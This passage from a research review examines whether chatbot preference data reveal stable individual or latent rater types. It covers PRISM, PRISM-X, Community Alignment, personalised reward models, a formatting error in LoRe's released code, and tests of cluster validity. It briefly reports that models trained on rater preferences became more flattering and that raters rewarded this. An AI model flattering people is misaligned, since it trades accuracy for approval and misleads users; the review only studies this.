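Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which values the responses expressed. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. The researchers calculate that these responses match only 41% of people's preferences. People choosing at random would produce about 40% if the cut-off were at the midpoint of both scales, so the figure is less striking than it seems. It also leaves out the default responses, which many people chose.

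There is stronger evidence that models' responses are alike. Developers collecting preferences usually sample the responses to a prompt independently. When the researchers sampled four responses from one model, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%, averaged over the models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably add variety in values. When someone who was procrastinating asked GPT-4o to chat, it began all four responses with "Of course!" and asked much the same question in each.

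This limits any method for finding latent types, because a choice is evidence about a rater's type only if the types would choose differently. In the earlier example of two types that choose response X 80% and 20% of the time, a single choice made one type four times as likely as the other. But if the two responses are equally secular, religious raters may choose the first one as often as secular raters do. Their choices then provide no evidence about their type, however many such comparisons they make. A clustering algorithm may still find types in such data, but those types will reflect other differences between the responses, such as length or tone.

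More varied sets of responses make a large difference even when a rater answers few questions. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot preferences, the median rater had six conversations. If each conversation began with a set that had a 15% chance of including a traditional response, 38% of raters with six conversations would never see one in their opening choices. If the chance were 60%, only 0.4% would never see one.

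### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues reached that 60% with a method they call negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. This prompt also raised the share of sets with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%. For the procrastinator, one of GPT-4o's new responses suggested spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

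To test whether the extra variety helps a model learn preferences, they took the prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o play a rater who always favoured one value, and trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's responses closer to the value than the original model's, where 50% means no change. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

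| Value the simulated rater favoured | Independent responses from one model | Independent responses from 21 models | Negatively correlated responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 different models barely helped, because they tend to express the same values. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The simulated rater was perfectly consistent in its aims, so the poor results with independent sampling come mainly from the responses it was given. Real raters care about many things at once, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would reveal preferences unrelated to these two scales.

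The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes the dataset suitable for the person-specific models discussed in the next section. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people responded to the same choice.

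The dataset is less suitable than the YouGov survey for comparing countries because its samples are not nationally representative. In India, 69% of the raters are men and 74% are under 35, while in France half have at least some graduate education. All the raters also had to know some English. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. A difference between the Indian and French raters could therefore reflect education as much as nationality.

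## Chatbot preferences of individuals: what person-specific models add

Group labels barely predict which chatbot response a person will choose, and Prolific found that latent preference classes did not help either. This may be because people's choices contain few stable differences for types to capture. To test this, researchers give a model separate terms for each rater and check whether it predicts that rater's other choices better than a model that treats everyone alike. A latent type describes a rater more coarsely than personal terms do, so if personal terms don't improve predictions, types built from the same reward functions are unlikely to improve them much.

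The test needs data that record who made each choice. PRISM and Community Alignment (the five-country dataset described in the previous section) are public datasets that do this.

### PRISM: ratings linked to 1,500 people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Project*. Participants first answered a survey about their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country. They also wrote a few sentences about their values and a few about how an AI should behave. At the end of 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or on something controversial.

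Each participant rated up to four chatbots' responses to an opening message, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated chatbot, which gave two responses to every further message. These later pairs were much more alike than the opening responses, so they provide less evidence about what a rater likes.

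Kirk and colleagues found that people's backgrounds have some influence on what they talk about. They tested 638 associations between raters' characteristics and conversation topics, and 73 were significant at the 1% level, compared with about six expected by chance. For example, women and nonbinary people were more likely than men to discuss gender, and people over 55 were more likely than those under 25 to discuss elections.

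The chatbots' ranking also changed with the raters' region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among people born in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset and found that the middle of the ranking varied a good deal between samples. A region needed only 20 raters to be included, so chance could have produced some of the regional shifts.

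When asked what they wanted from an AI, most people agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Yet Sorensen and colleagues' value-profile clusters on PRISM mostly concern style, such as a preference for simple or nuanced answers, and the results are noisy.

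*PEARL* (2026) calculates each person's average rating of each chatbot. Even for the chatbot that people agreed about most, these averages had a standard deviation of more than 13 points across people. This spread could come from differences in taste or in how leniently people rate. Many of the averages are also based on only one or two opening responses.

### Leniency without a change in choices

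Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much of the variation is leniency and other differences in how people use the scale. Raj trained one reward model on all the PRISM raters together, then fitted a straight line for each rater j:

rating = α_j × (reward model's score) + β_j

The offset β_j is the rater's leniency, and the slope α_j is how strongly their ratings respond to a better score. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so Raj moved each one towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate received a weight of

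ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the final value is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average.

The personal lines reduced the typical error on held-out ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). The offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%, so most of the gain came from accounting for raters' leniency. But the model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater would prefer stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores.

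The lines were also only weakly related to demographics. Raj compared them with six recorded attributes, and the only clear association, between gender and the offset, explained 1.8% of the variance. (Raj's six include political orientation, which Kirk and colleagues do not list among their survey questions.) PRISM raters therefore differ in stable ways that match no recorded group, but a chatbot developer can't use leniency to choose a better response for someone.

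### A blind test with the same people

Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had each of them compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.
- For the pooled model, the researchers trained the base model further on everyone's PRISM ratings.
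- The personalised model learned from the same ratings, but it also learned ten vectors for each rater, which it reads before the rater's message. Each rater's vectors are a weighted blend of a shared set, much like the weighted reward functions in LoRe.
- The prompted model was an ordinary Llama model with instructions that described the rater. Some participants got a version with only demographic information, such as age, gender and employment. Others got one that also included a summary of their past conversations and preferences, written by GPT-4o.

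Participants held four conversations, one of them about emotional wellbeing, a subject that PRISM had not assigned. They chose the best of four opening responses, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
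| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training a pooled model on everyone's ratings produced about three quarters of the personalised model's advantage over the base model. Personalisation added another 1.46 points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). The gap in first choices between the personalised and pooled models narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). It implies that raters would pick the personalised model about 53% of the time if they had to choose between the two. The rankings after the full conversations showed no clear difference (p = 0.31).

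This small gain might not come entirely from personalization. The two models differ in training method as well as in access to a rater's vectors, and no participant tried a model that used someone else's vectors. If another person's vectors worked just as well, the advantage would have to come from the training method.

### Why prompting did badly

Models with the summary prompt received an average rating of 59, and those with the demographic prompt received 52. The base model averaged about 59, judging by the personalised model's rating of 65 and its 5.8-point lead over the base model. The summary therefore made little difference, but the demographic prompt did about seven points worse than no personal information. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between their prompting conditions as minimal and usually combine them, but this gap is nearly six times its standard error.

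Response length explains much of prompting's deficit. Prompted models' opening responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and about 355 for the pooled and personalised models. Every additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the first choice by 1.57, so a response 44 characters shorter than the base model's should have 0.82 times the odds. The observed figure for prompting was 0.80. After adjustment for length, prompting's deficit in first choices and rankings was no longer significant.

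The instructions may have made the models terse, so the experiment doesn't show that demographic information misled them about people's tastes. Kirk and colleagues also used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models.

Length also helped the pooled and personalised models. Their extra 49 characters would raise the odds of a first choice by about 25%, while the actual increases were 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personalised one. After adjustment for length, the personalised model still had a significant advantage over the base model on every measure. The pooled model's advantage shrank more than the personalised model's.

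The pooled and personalised models were also more flattering, more likely to act like a friend and more specific in their answers, and participants rewarded all three qualities. Much of what the models learned from PRISM therefore seems to be tastes that most raters share.

### How consistent raters are with themselves

A person-specific model can predict someone's choices only as far as those choices are consistent. In PRISM-X, participants' top-ranked chatbot was also the one they had rated highest in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Both answers were about the same conversations in the same trial, rather than given two years apart, so a rater's favourite on a different day could well be less predictable.

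Consistency also seems to depend on the question. In the original PRISM data, a few people happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. The median difference between their two scores was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, so most repeated scores were nearly identical and a few were far apart. Of the participants who returned in 2025, 92% agreed that their 2023 description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

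Kirk and colleagues used the 68.8% as a benchmark for GPT-4o, which they asked to play each participant. They gave it the participant's demographics, self-written statements and four conversations, and it picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time. That is better than guessing, but some of the improvement would come from knowing what people generally prefer.

### Shared weights and personal deviations

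Reward Basis Decomposition, which Eldagla and colleagues published in November 2026, is the method described at the start that splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. The reward function for rater u is

r_u(a) = Σ_b (m_b + d_ub) R_b(a)

where m_b is the shared weight on the reward function R_b and d_ub is the rater's deviation from it. If the shared weight on a function is 1 and a rater's deviation is −1.5, that rater dislikes what most people like. A penalty on large deviations keeps raters close to the shared weights unless their choices justify a difference.

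Each R_b is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the response's embedding, a numerical description that an existing reward model computes from the prompt and the response. The researchers did not retrain that model.

They applied the method to 200 raters from Community Alignment with a median of 225 comparisons each. The fitted model predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than the existing reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Setting the person-specific deviations to zero hardly changed this accuracy. The deviations contributed −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between fits, so they are unlikely to add more than about 0.3 points for this model and these raters.

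Too strong a penalty could have hidden real differences, but removing it completely did not help. Restricting the test to the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons did not help either. Eldagla and colleagues also swapped weights between raters, a test that PRISM-X lacks. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a rater's own fitted weights predicted that rater's choices no better than the weights of another rater picked at random.

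### Recovering planted preferences

To check that the method can detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters who liked some qualities in a response and disliked others. At least two of these raters disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. A single set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, and each rater's own weights predicted 91%. Using another rater's weights lowered accuracy by 40 points on average.

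They also planted preferences in the real PRISM embeddings by dividing the raters into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction. Each rater was given 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, so this much data is enough for the method to find a preference of this kind.

However, the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weakest strength reported, it was half as long as a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would contain about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length. The planted preference would then be about 32 times as large as the typical difference between two responses in any one direction. Embeddings are not spread that evenly, but the test still provides little evidence about weak preferences.

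### A formatting error and other shortcuts

The finding conflicts with earlier results for LoRe, the method that Eldagla and colleagues adapted. In 2025, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out PRISM choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. LoRe had fewer than four training examples per rater on average.

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with added brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the rejected response from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem because the rejected responses there had the same added punctuation.

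With this error, LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 0.98. Once both responses had the same format, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the existing reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues report that the error affected the published accuracy figures, citing private correspondence with LoRe's creators. The error may not explain the whole published gap, since a pooled model could have used the same punctuation, but the 71.0% figure is no longer good evidence of individual preferences.

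On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of held-out ones, which means it had largely memorised the training data. Personal weights from such a model would reflect chance details of a rater's past choices, and clusters of those weights would be no more meaningful.

Other shortcuts are harder to see. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on both datasets and studied which features accounted for the models' performance. On PRISM, the most important feature was which chatbot wrote each response. The reward models did not receive the chatbots' names, so they must have relied on differences in style.

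On Community Alignment, the reward models did markedly worse on new raters who had at most a secondary education. Almost all of these raters came from a second wave of recruitment, so the drop may not reflect a demographic difference in preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the raters were recruited. A latent type could match an education group for the same reason.

### Studies that report a gain

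*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalised reward models on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts. On PRISM, the existing reward model scored 59.5% and a pooled model scored 64.4%. These scores are close to the 59.0% and 63.3% that Eldagla and colleagues obtained on corrected data, so the formatting error probably didn't affect this comparison.

Meta Reward Modeling, the paper's own method, also gives each rater weights on shared reward functions. It differs in training the starting weights so that a small adjustment based on a few of a rater's choices improves predictions of that rater's other choices. The comparison also includes PAL, the prototype method described at the start, and SynthesizeMe, which uses a language model to write a persona for each rater.

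| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.3% |

The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaged over raters who were in the training data and new raters who supplied some examples. On PRISM, the best method beats the pooled model by half a point. PAL, the method whose prototypes are most like latent types, does worse than the pooled model. A newer embedding raised the best score to 65.3%, but Cai and colleagues did not report a pooled model with that embedding, so the additional gain may not come from modeling individual raters.

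The largest gain is 1.2 points on the Reddit data, where each rater in the training data supplied 150 comparisons. This suggests personal adjustments become more useful with more data per rater, although there are only 40 Reddit raters and they judged summaries, not chatbot responses. Some of the gain might come from better shared functions. Setting the personal adjustments to zero, as in Reward Basis Decomposition, would separate the two effects.

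Raj reports much larger gains, of 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points, from a method with three steps. Raj corrected the reward model's scores for each rater's use of the scale, relabelled the training comparisons and trained new chatbot models on them, then tested these models on people who were not in the training data. The gains may reflect cleaner training data, but they are not evidence that a model can learn one person's tastes from that person's past choices.

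*P-GenRM* (2026), which groups raters around prototypes when it makes a prediction, is a stronger candidate. According to Raj, it predicts PRISM ratings more accurately than Raj's personal lines do. But Raj measured accuracy by the error in predicted scores, which a model can lower by learning how leniently each person rates.

Researchers can also look for personal differences where they are most likely to appear. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) filters PRISM to create a benchmark, which *P-GenRM* also uses. The benchmark keeps only raters with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o mini considered suitable for personalisation, and pairs of responses on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. A gain from a person-specific model on these comparisons would show that personal preferences exist, but it would overstate how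 much they matter in ordinary conversations.

### What the null result leaves open

Too few ratings could plausibly explain the null result on PRISM, where raters had about six conversations each. That explanation is much less plausible for Community Alignment, where raters made many more comparisons and the responses were designed to express different values. However, Eldagla and colleagues used only English comparisons and only 200 raters, which probably removed some of the cultural variety.

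The choice of embedding may matter more. The researchers used one embedding model, which its developers had trained to score responses the same way for everyone. This training could discard features that people disagree about, since those features don't help predict the average preference. The tests with planted preferences could not reveal any such loss, because the researchers defined those preferences using the same embedding.

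The reward functions are also linear. A rater might like numbered lists in recipes but dislike them in personal advice. A linear function can represent this preference only if the embedding already encodes the combination of format and subject. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

PRISM-X had fewer of these restrictions because it trained a whole language model and had raters judge newly written responses. Its 1.46-point gain could therefore come from personal preferences that Reward Basis Decomposition cannot represent, but it could equally come from the difference in training method. Either way, the two results are compatible, since a model that wins 53% of the time against a pooled model has learned either very little about each person or something that seldom affects their choice.

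A pooled model may also account for some individual differences without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can depend on the kinds of question they ask. If religious people ask more questions about faith and prefer a certain kind of answer, a pooled model can learn to favor that kind of answer for questions about faith. Personal terms would then improve predictions only where two people ask the same question and want different answers.

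## What a cluster that matches no recorded group can be

Some clusters, such as the tolerant and sensitive raters that Sorensen and colleagues found in the chatbot safety data, predict ratings well but match none of the recorded groups. Such a cluster could reflect a value or taste that nobody asked about, a response style, a different reading of the instructions or a combination of recorded attributes. It could also be noise. If the cluster reflects a value, a developer could adapt the chatbot to it, but if raters misunderstood the instructions, the developer should rewrite them.

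Most of these explanations predict different test results:

| Explanation | Do separate halves of the ratings give the same clusters? | Do the clusters survive removing each rater's mean and spread? | Do they predict choices on a new topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded value or taste | Yes | Yes, unless it only raises or lowers all ratings | Yes, if it matters for that topic |
| Response style | Yes | No | No, only how high the ratings are |
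| Different reading of the instructions | Yes | Usually | Only under the same instructions |
| Noise | No | No | No |

The table doesn't include combinations of attributes because they describe who is in a cluster, not why its members rate alike. Young women, for example, could form a cluster because they share either a taste or a response style.

### Tastes that nobody recorded

Datasets usually record a few attributes, such as age and gender. Any taste that affects ratings but is unrelated to those attributes will produce clusters whose members differ in them. A preference for short answers is a likely example.

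Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of chatbot comparisons. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes: underspecified tasks, the style of the chatbot's responses, refusals and errors.

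| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages overlap because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes, and that over 75% involve factors such as technical level, length or an underspecified prompt.

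However, they classified comparisons rather than people. The same person might prefer a long answer to one question and a short answer to the next, and then there would be no stable type to find. Adding person-specific terms gave no gain on Community Alignment, which suggests that this happens often.

The researchers also inferred the causes without asking the raters, which is risky. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), raters judged whether one sentence implies another and explained their answers. Their reasons agreed poorly with those linguists had proposed for the raters' disagreements (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement).

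Researchers can test for a stable taste by finding clusters on one topic, keeping each person in the same cluster, and predicting their choices on another topic. Andreou and Sirivianos did this with notes about COVID and Ukraine. If the taste is for brevity, clusters based on travel questions should also predict which of two recipes people choose, especially when the recipes differ only in length.

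### Response styles in surveys

Clusters based on response style can pass some of the same tests as clusters based on real tastes. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* cites research suggesting that response styles are stable over time and consistent across questionnaires about different traits. Such clusters should therefore reappear when researchers refit the model on half of each person's ratings.

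The habits are also common. According to research cited in *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* (Kutscher, Crayen and Eid, 2017), 25–30% of survey respondents favour the ends of a scale, 11–33% favour the middle, and 32–52% tend to agree with statements regardless of their content.

Kutscher and colleagues analysed how 7,036 Australian employees rated five aspects of their jobs from 0 to 10. They used a mixture model in which each latent class has its own thresholds for moving from one number to the next, and found three classes. The largest, 40% of employees, distinguished up to six levels of satisfaction. Another 33% tended to reduce the scale to its two ends, and the remaining 27% mainly used the two lowest and two highest numbers.

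These classes were related to some recorded attributes. The odds of being in the class that favoured the two ends, rather than the largest class, were 2.5 times as high for part-time workers and 1.5 times as high for women. The odds ratio for age was 1.02, apparently for each year, so a 30-year age difference would multiply the odds by about 1.8. Kutscher and colleagues say that age hardly separates the classes, but they base this on the 1.02 figure. Clusters can therefore differ in age or gender because their members use the scale differently, even if they like the same things.

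### Removing leniency: a worked example

Suppose five people rate the same four responses from 1 to 10:

| Rater | W | X | Y | Z | Mean | Ratings minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lenient) | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
| 2 (lenient) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
| 3 (strict) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
| 4 (strict) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +2, +1, −1, −2 |
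| 5 (lenient, opposite taste) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |

Raters 1 to 4 rank the responses identically. The distance between two raters is the square root of the sum of their squared rating differences. It is 2 between the two lenient raters, 2 between the two strict ones, and at least 6 between a lenient rater and a strict one. K-means would therefore divide the four raters into a lenient cluster and a strict one. Centring the ratings (subtracting each rater's mean) reduces all the distances to 0, so the clusters disappear.

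If we add rater 5, K-means on the raw ratings puts this person in the lenient cluster, with two people who have exactly the opposite taste. After centring, it puts rater 5 alone in one cluster and the other four raters in the second.

Centring doesn't remove the effect of a habit of using extreme ratings. Someone who rated the responses 10, 8, 4 and 2 would have centred ratings of +4, +2, −2 and −4, twice as far from zero as those of raters 1 to 4. Dividing each person's centred ratings by their standard deviation removes this difference too.

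Both steps can remove real differences. Centring would probably remove the tolerant and sensitive clusters in the chatbot safety data, whether tolerance is a conviction or a rating habit. Asking the same people to rate something harmless on a similar scale could help distinguish the two, because a general habit should show up there too. The spread of a person's ratings can also be meaningful. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, people with higher emotional intelligence chose extreme ratings more often for answers that were clearly right or wrong.

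Centring also assumes that everyone rated comparable items. Otherwise, a person who happened to see four poor responses would look strict. A many-facet Rasch model avoids this problem by estimating strictness and content together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe one for a dataset in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments:

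log(P(answer k) / P(answer k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is how hateful comment n is, δ_i is how hard it is to get a high answer on question i, α_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the threshold for answer k. A rater with higher severity is less likely to rate a given comment as hateful. If an average rater is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, a rater whose severity is one unit higher chooses the more hateful of the two 27% of the time. Researchers can then cluster what the model leaves unexplained.

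### Different readings of the instructions

People who want the same things can give different ratings if they understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which could mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. People also read scales differently. *General mixture item response models with different item response structures* models surveys in which some people treat the middle option as a real position and others as a way of not answering.

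Researchers can look for such differences by asking people from each cluster to explain several of their choices, then having someone who doesn't know which cluster each person is in sort the explanations. If one cluster mostly mentions facts and another mostly comfort, they may have understood "helpful" differently. Repeating the question won't expose this, because each person can apply their own reading consistently.

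A single explanation is weak evidence about a person. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier identified the rater 57% of the time from one label and explanation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 explanations. The researchers also shuffled the raters' identities within each item and found the differences in writing style were much larger than chance would produce.

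Explanations can also reveal differences that clustering the labels would miss. For about 13% of the items in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, people gave the same label but understood the text differently.

People may invent reasons after choosing, so an experiment is more convincing than asking them why. Researchers could define "helpful" for a random half of the raters and cluster each half separately. If the clusters appear only among raters who received no definition, they probably come from different readings of the word. In D3CODE, a definition of extremely offensive language only partly removed the regional differences.

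### Combinations of recorded attributes

Comparing clusters with one attribute at a time can miss a group defined by a combination of two. Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men are equally common, and one cluster contains 80% of the young women and older men but only 20% of the older women and young men. Half its members are women and half are young, so it looks balanced on both attributes. Yet a person's age group and gender together predict with 80% accuracy whether they belong to the cluster.

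The test is to predict cluster membership from combinations of attributes for raters who were not in the training data. New raters are important because a rare combination can identify one person, as in the text-rating tasks. Testing many combinations also produces false positives. Maurer and colleagues considered up to 19 rater characteristics per dataset, which makes up to 171 pairs, and about nine of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Shuffling whole profiles between raters, as suggested for the news clusters, gives the right baseline. A second dataset is also useful because the patterns that Maurer and colleagues found varied considerably between datasets.

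A combination is an unlikely explanation for the chatbot safety clusters, since all five recorded attributes together barely helped to predict those ratings.

### Clusters in structureless data

Many clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any, as *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out. Suppose people's sensitivity to offensive comments follows a bell curve. Dividing them at the mean produces a tolerant cluster and a sensitive one, and cluster membership explains 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance in sensitivity. But there is no gap between the clusters, and people just on either side of the boundary are nearly identical, so the clusters divide a real dimension without being distinct types.

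A simulation can show how distinct the clusters would look if everyone shared one preference. A standard version, SigClust, uses the cluster index, which is the variation within clusters divided by the total variation (*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, 2013). It compares the real index with results from a single bell-shaped population, which the same algorithm has also divided into two (*Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations*, 2023). For ratings, the procedure could be:

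1. Estimate each item's average rating, each rater's leniency and the size of the remaining variation.
2. Simulate the same number of raters, who rate the same items as the real ones. Give them the estimated leniency and random variation, but one shared set of preferences, and round their ratings to the scale.
3. Run the same algorithm on the simulated ratings, including the step that chooses the number of clusters.
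4. Calculate the cluster index.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the simulated index is as low as the real one.

Because the simulated raters differ in leniency, leniency alone can't explain a clearly lower index in the real data. Rounding matters because ratings on a five-point scale don't follow a bell curve. *Clustering strategy and method selection* warns that skewed data or outliers can produce a significant result when there are no meaningful clusters, and that a significant result doesn't validate every cluster. *The elbow statistic* (2026) found that the number of clusters detected in structureless data depended on the reference data used for comparison.

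### How often people repeat their own ratings

Preference types can be stable only if people's ratings are stable. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were judging offensiveness, sentiment, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a phrase refers to something. People gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, while two different people agreed in 66.7%.

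The gap shows how much of the disagreement comes from stable personal differences. If a person's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable tendencies, the share of the variation in an item's labels that these tendencies explain is

(self-agreement − agreement between people) / (1 − agreement between people)

Even a perfect model of each rater could explain no more than 7.5 / 33.3, or about 23%. But the sample was small, and the researchers had chosen texts that earlier raters disagreed about.

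Abercrombie and colleagues found that comparing the two kinds of agreement did not separate subjective items, on which people disagree with each other but are consistent, from ambiguous ones, on which they also contradict themselves. Experts' judgements of which items were subjective or ambiguous had no significant relation to either kind of agreement, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

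People's preferences between chatbot responses can be similarly unsteady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ratings of how similar two responses were, on a five-point scale, were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). All 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity were within one point of the original.

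Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical response differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 57% the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. The scores in these cases may also have depended on which other responses were on the screen. But most repeated scores in PRISM were nearly identical.

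Inconsistent raters could form their own cluster. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency. An algorithm could therefore find a "tolerant" type that matches no recorded group and consists largely of inconsistent people. If most prompts are quite harmful, random answers alone could make raters look tolerant, because such answers average about 50.

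### Fitting the model on half of the ratings

A split-half test checks whether a person's cluster is stable. Researchers randomly divide each person's ratings in two, fit the model to each half, and compare the two sets of cluster assignments with the adjusted Rand index. If the clusters are noise, the index should be close to 0.

A low index can also mean there were too few ratings. Take the two types described at the start, which choose response X 80% and 20% of the time, and suppose the model has estimated those rates exactly. With one comparison in each half, only 68% of people would receive the same assignment twice, and the index would be 0.13. With five in each half, 89% would, and the index would be 0.61. Researchers should therefore check whether the index rises as they add ratings.

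Artefacts are harder to detect than noise because they can affect all the ratings in the same way, as the punctuation error in LoRe's data did. Researchers can guard against them better by checking how the data were processed and repeating the study with newly collected ratings.

### Descriptions that people may reject

If a cluster passes these tests, researchers still have to describe it, and the description may be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that value profiles are guesses. Several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and which one the encoder produces may be arbitrary. Someone who objects to jokes about religion may be devout, value courtesy or just be a strict rater. If all three descriptions predict the held-out ratings equally well, accuracy can't show which is right. Psychologists who use exploratory mixture models have a similar problem. Seitz, Alagöz and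 Meiser (2025), in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, note that researchers usually interpret the classes only after finding them. They instead specify in advance how each class should respond.

An accurate description may also be unwelcome, because people who agree to rate comments haven't necessarily agreed to let a model infer their politics or religion. Sorensen and colleagues propose clusters partly to reduce this privacy problem, since many people share each cluster's profile. But membership can still reveal such traits. In the political survey, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives.

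Their main reply is that people can read and correct a written profile, which they can hardly do with a vector of numbers. People could also write their own profiles, perhaps helped by an interview, and choose what to disclose. Sorensen and colleagues add that people can choose their values to some extent, but not their country of birth. It may therefore be fairer to represent people by the values they endorse than by the groups they belong to.

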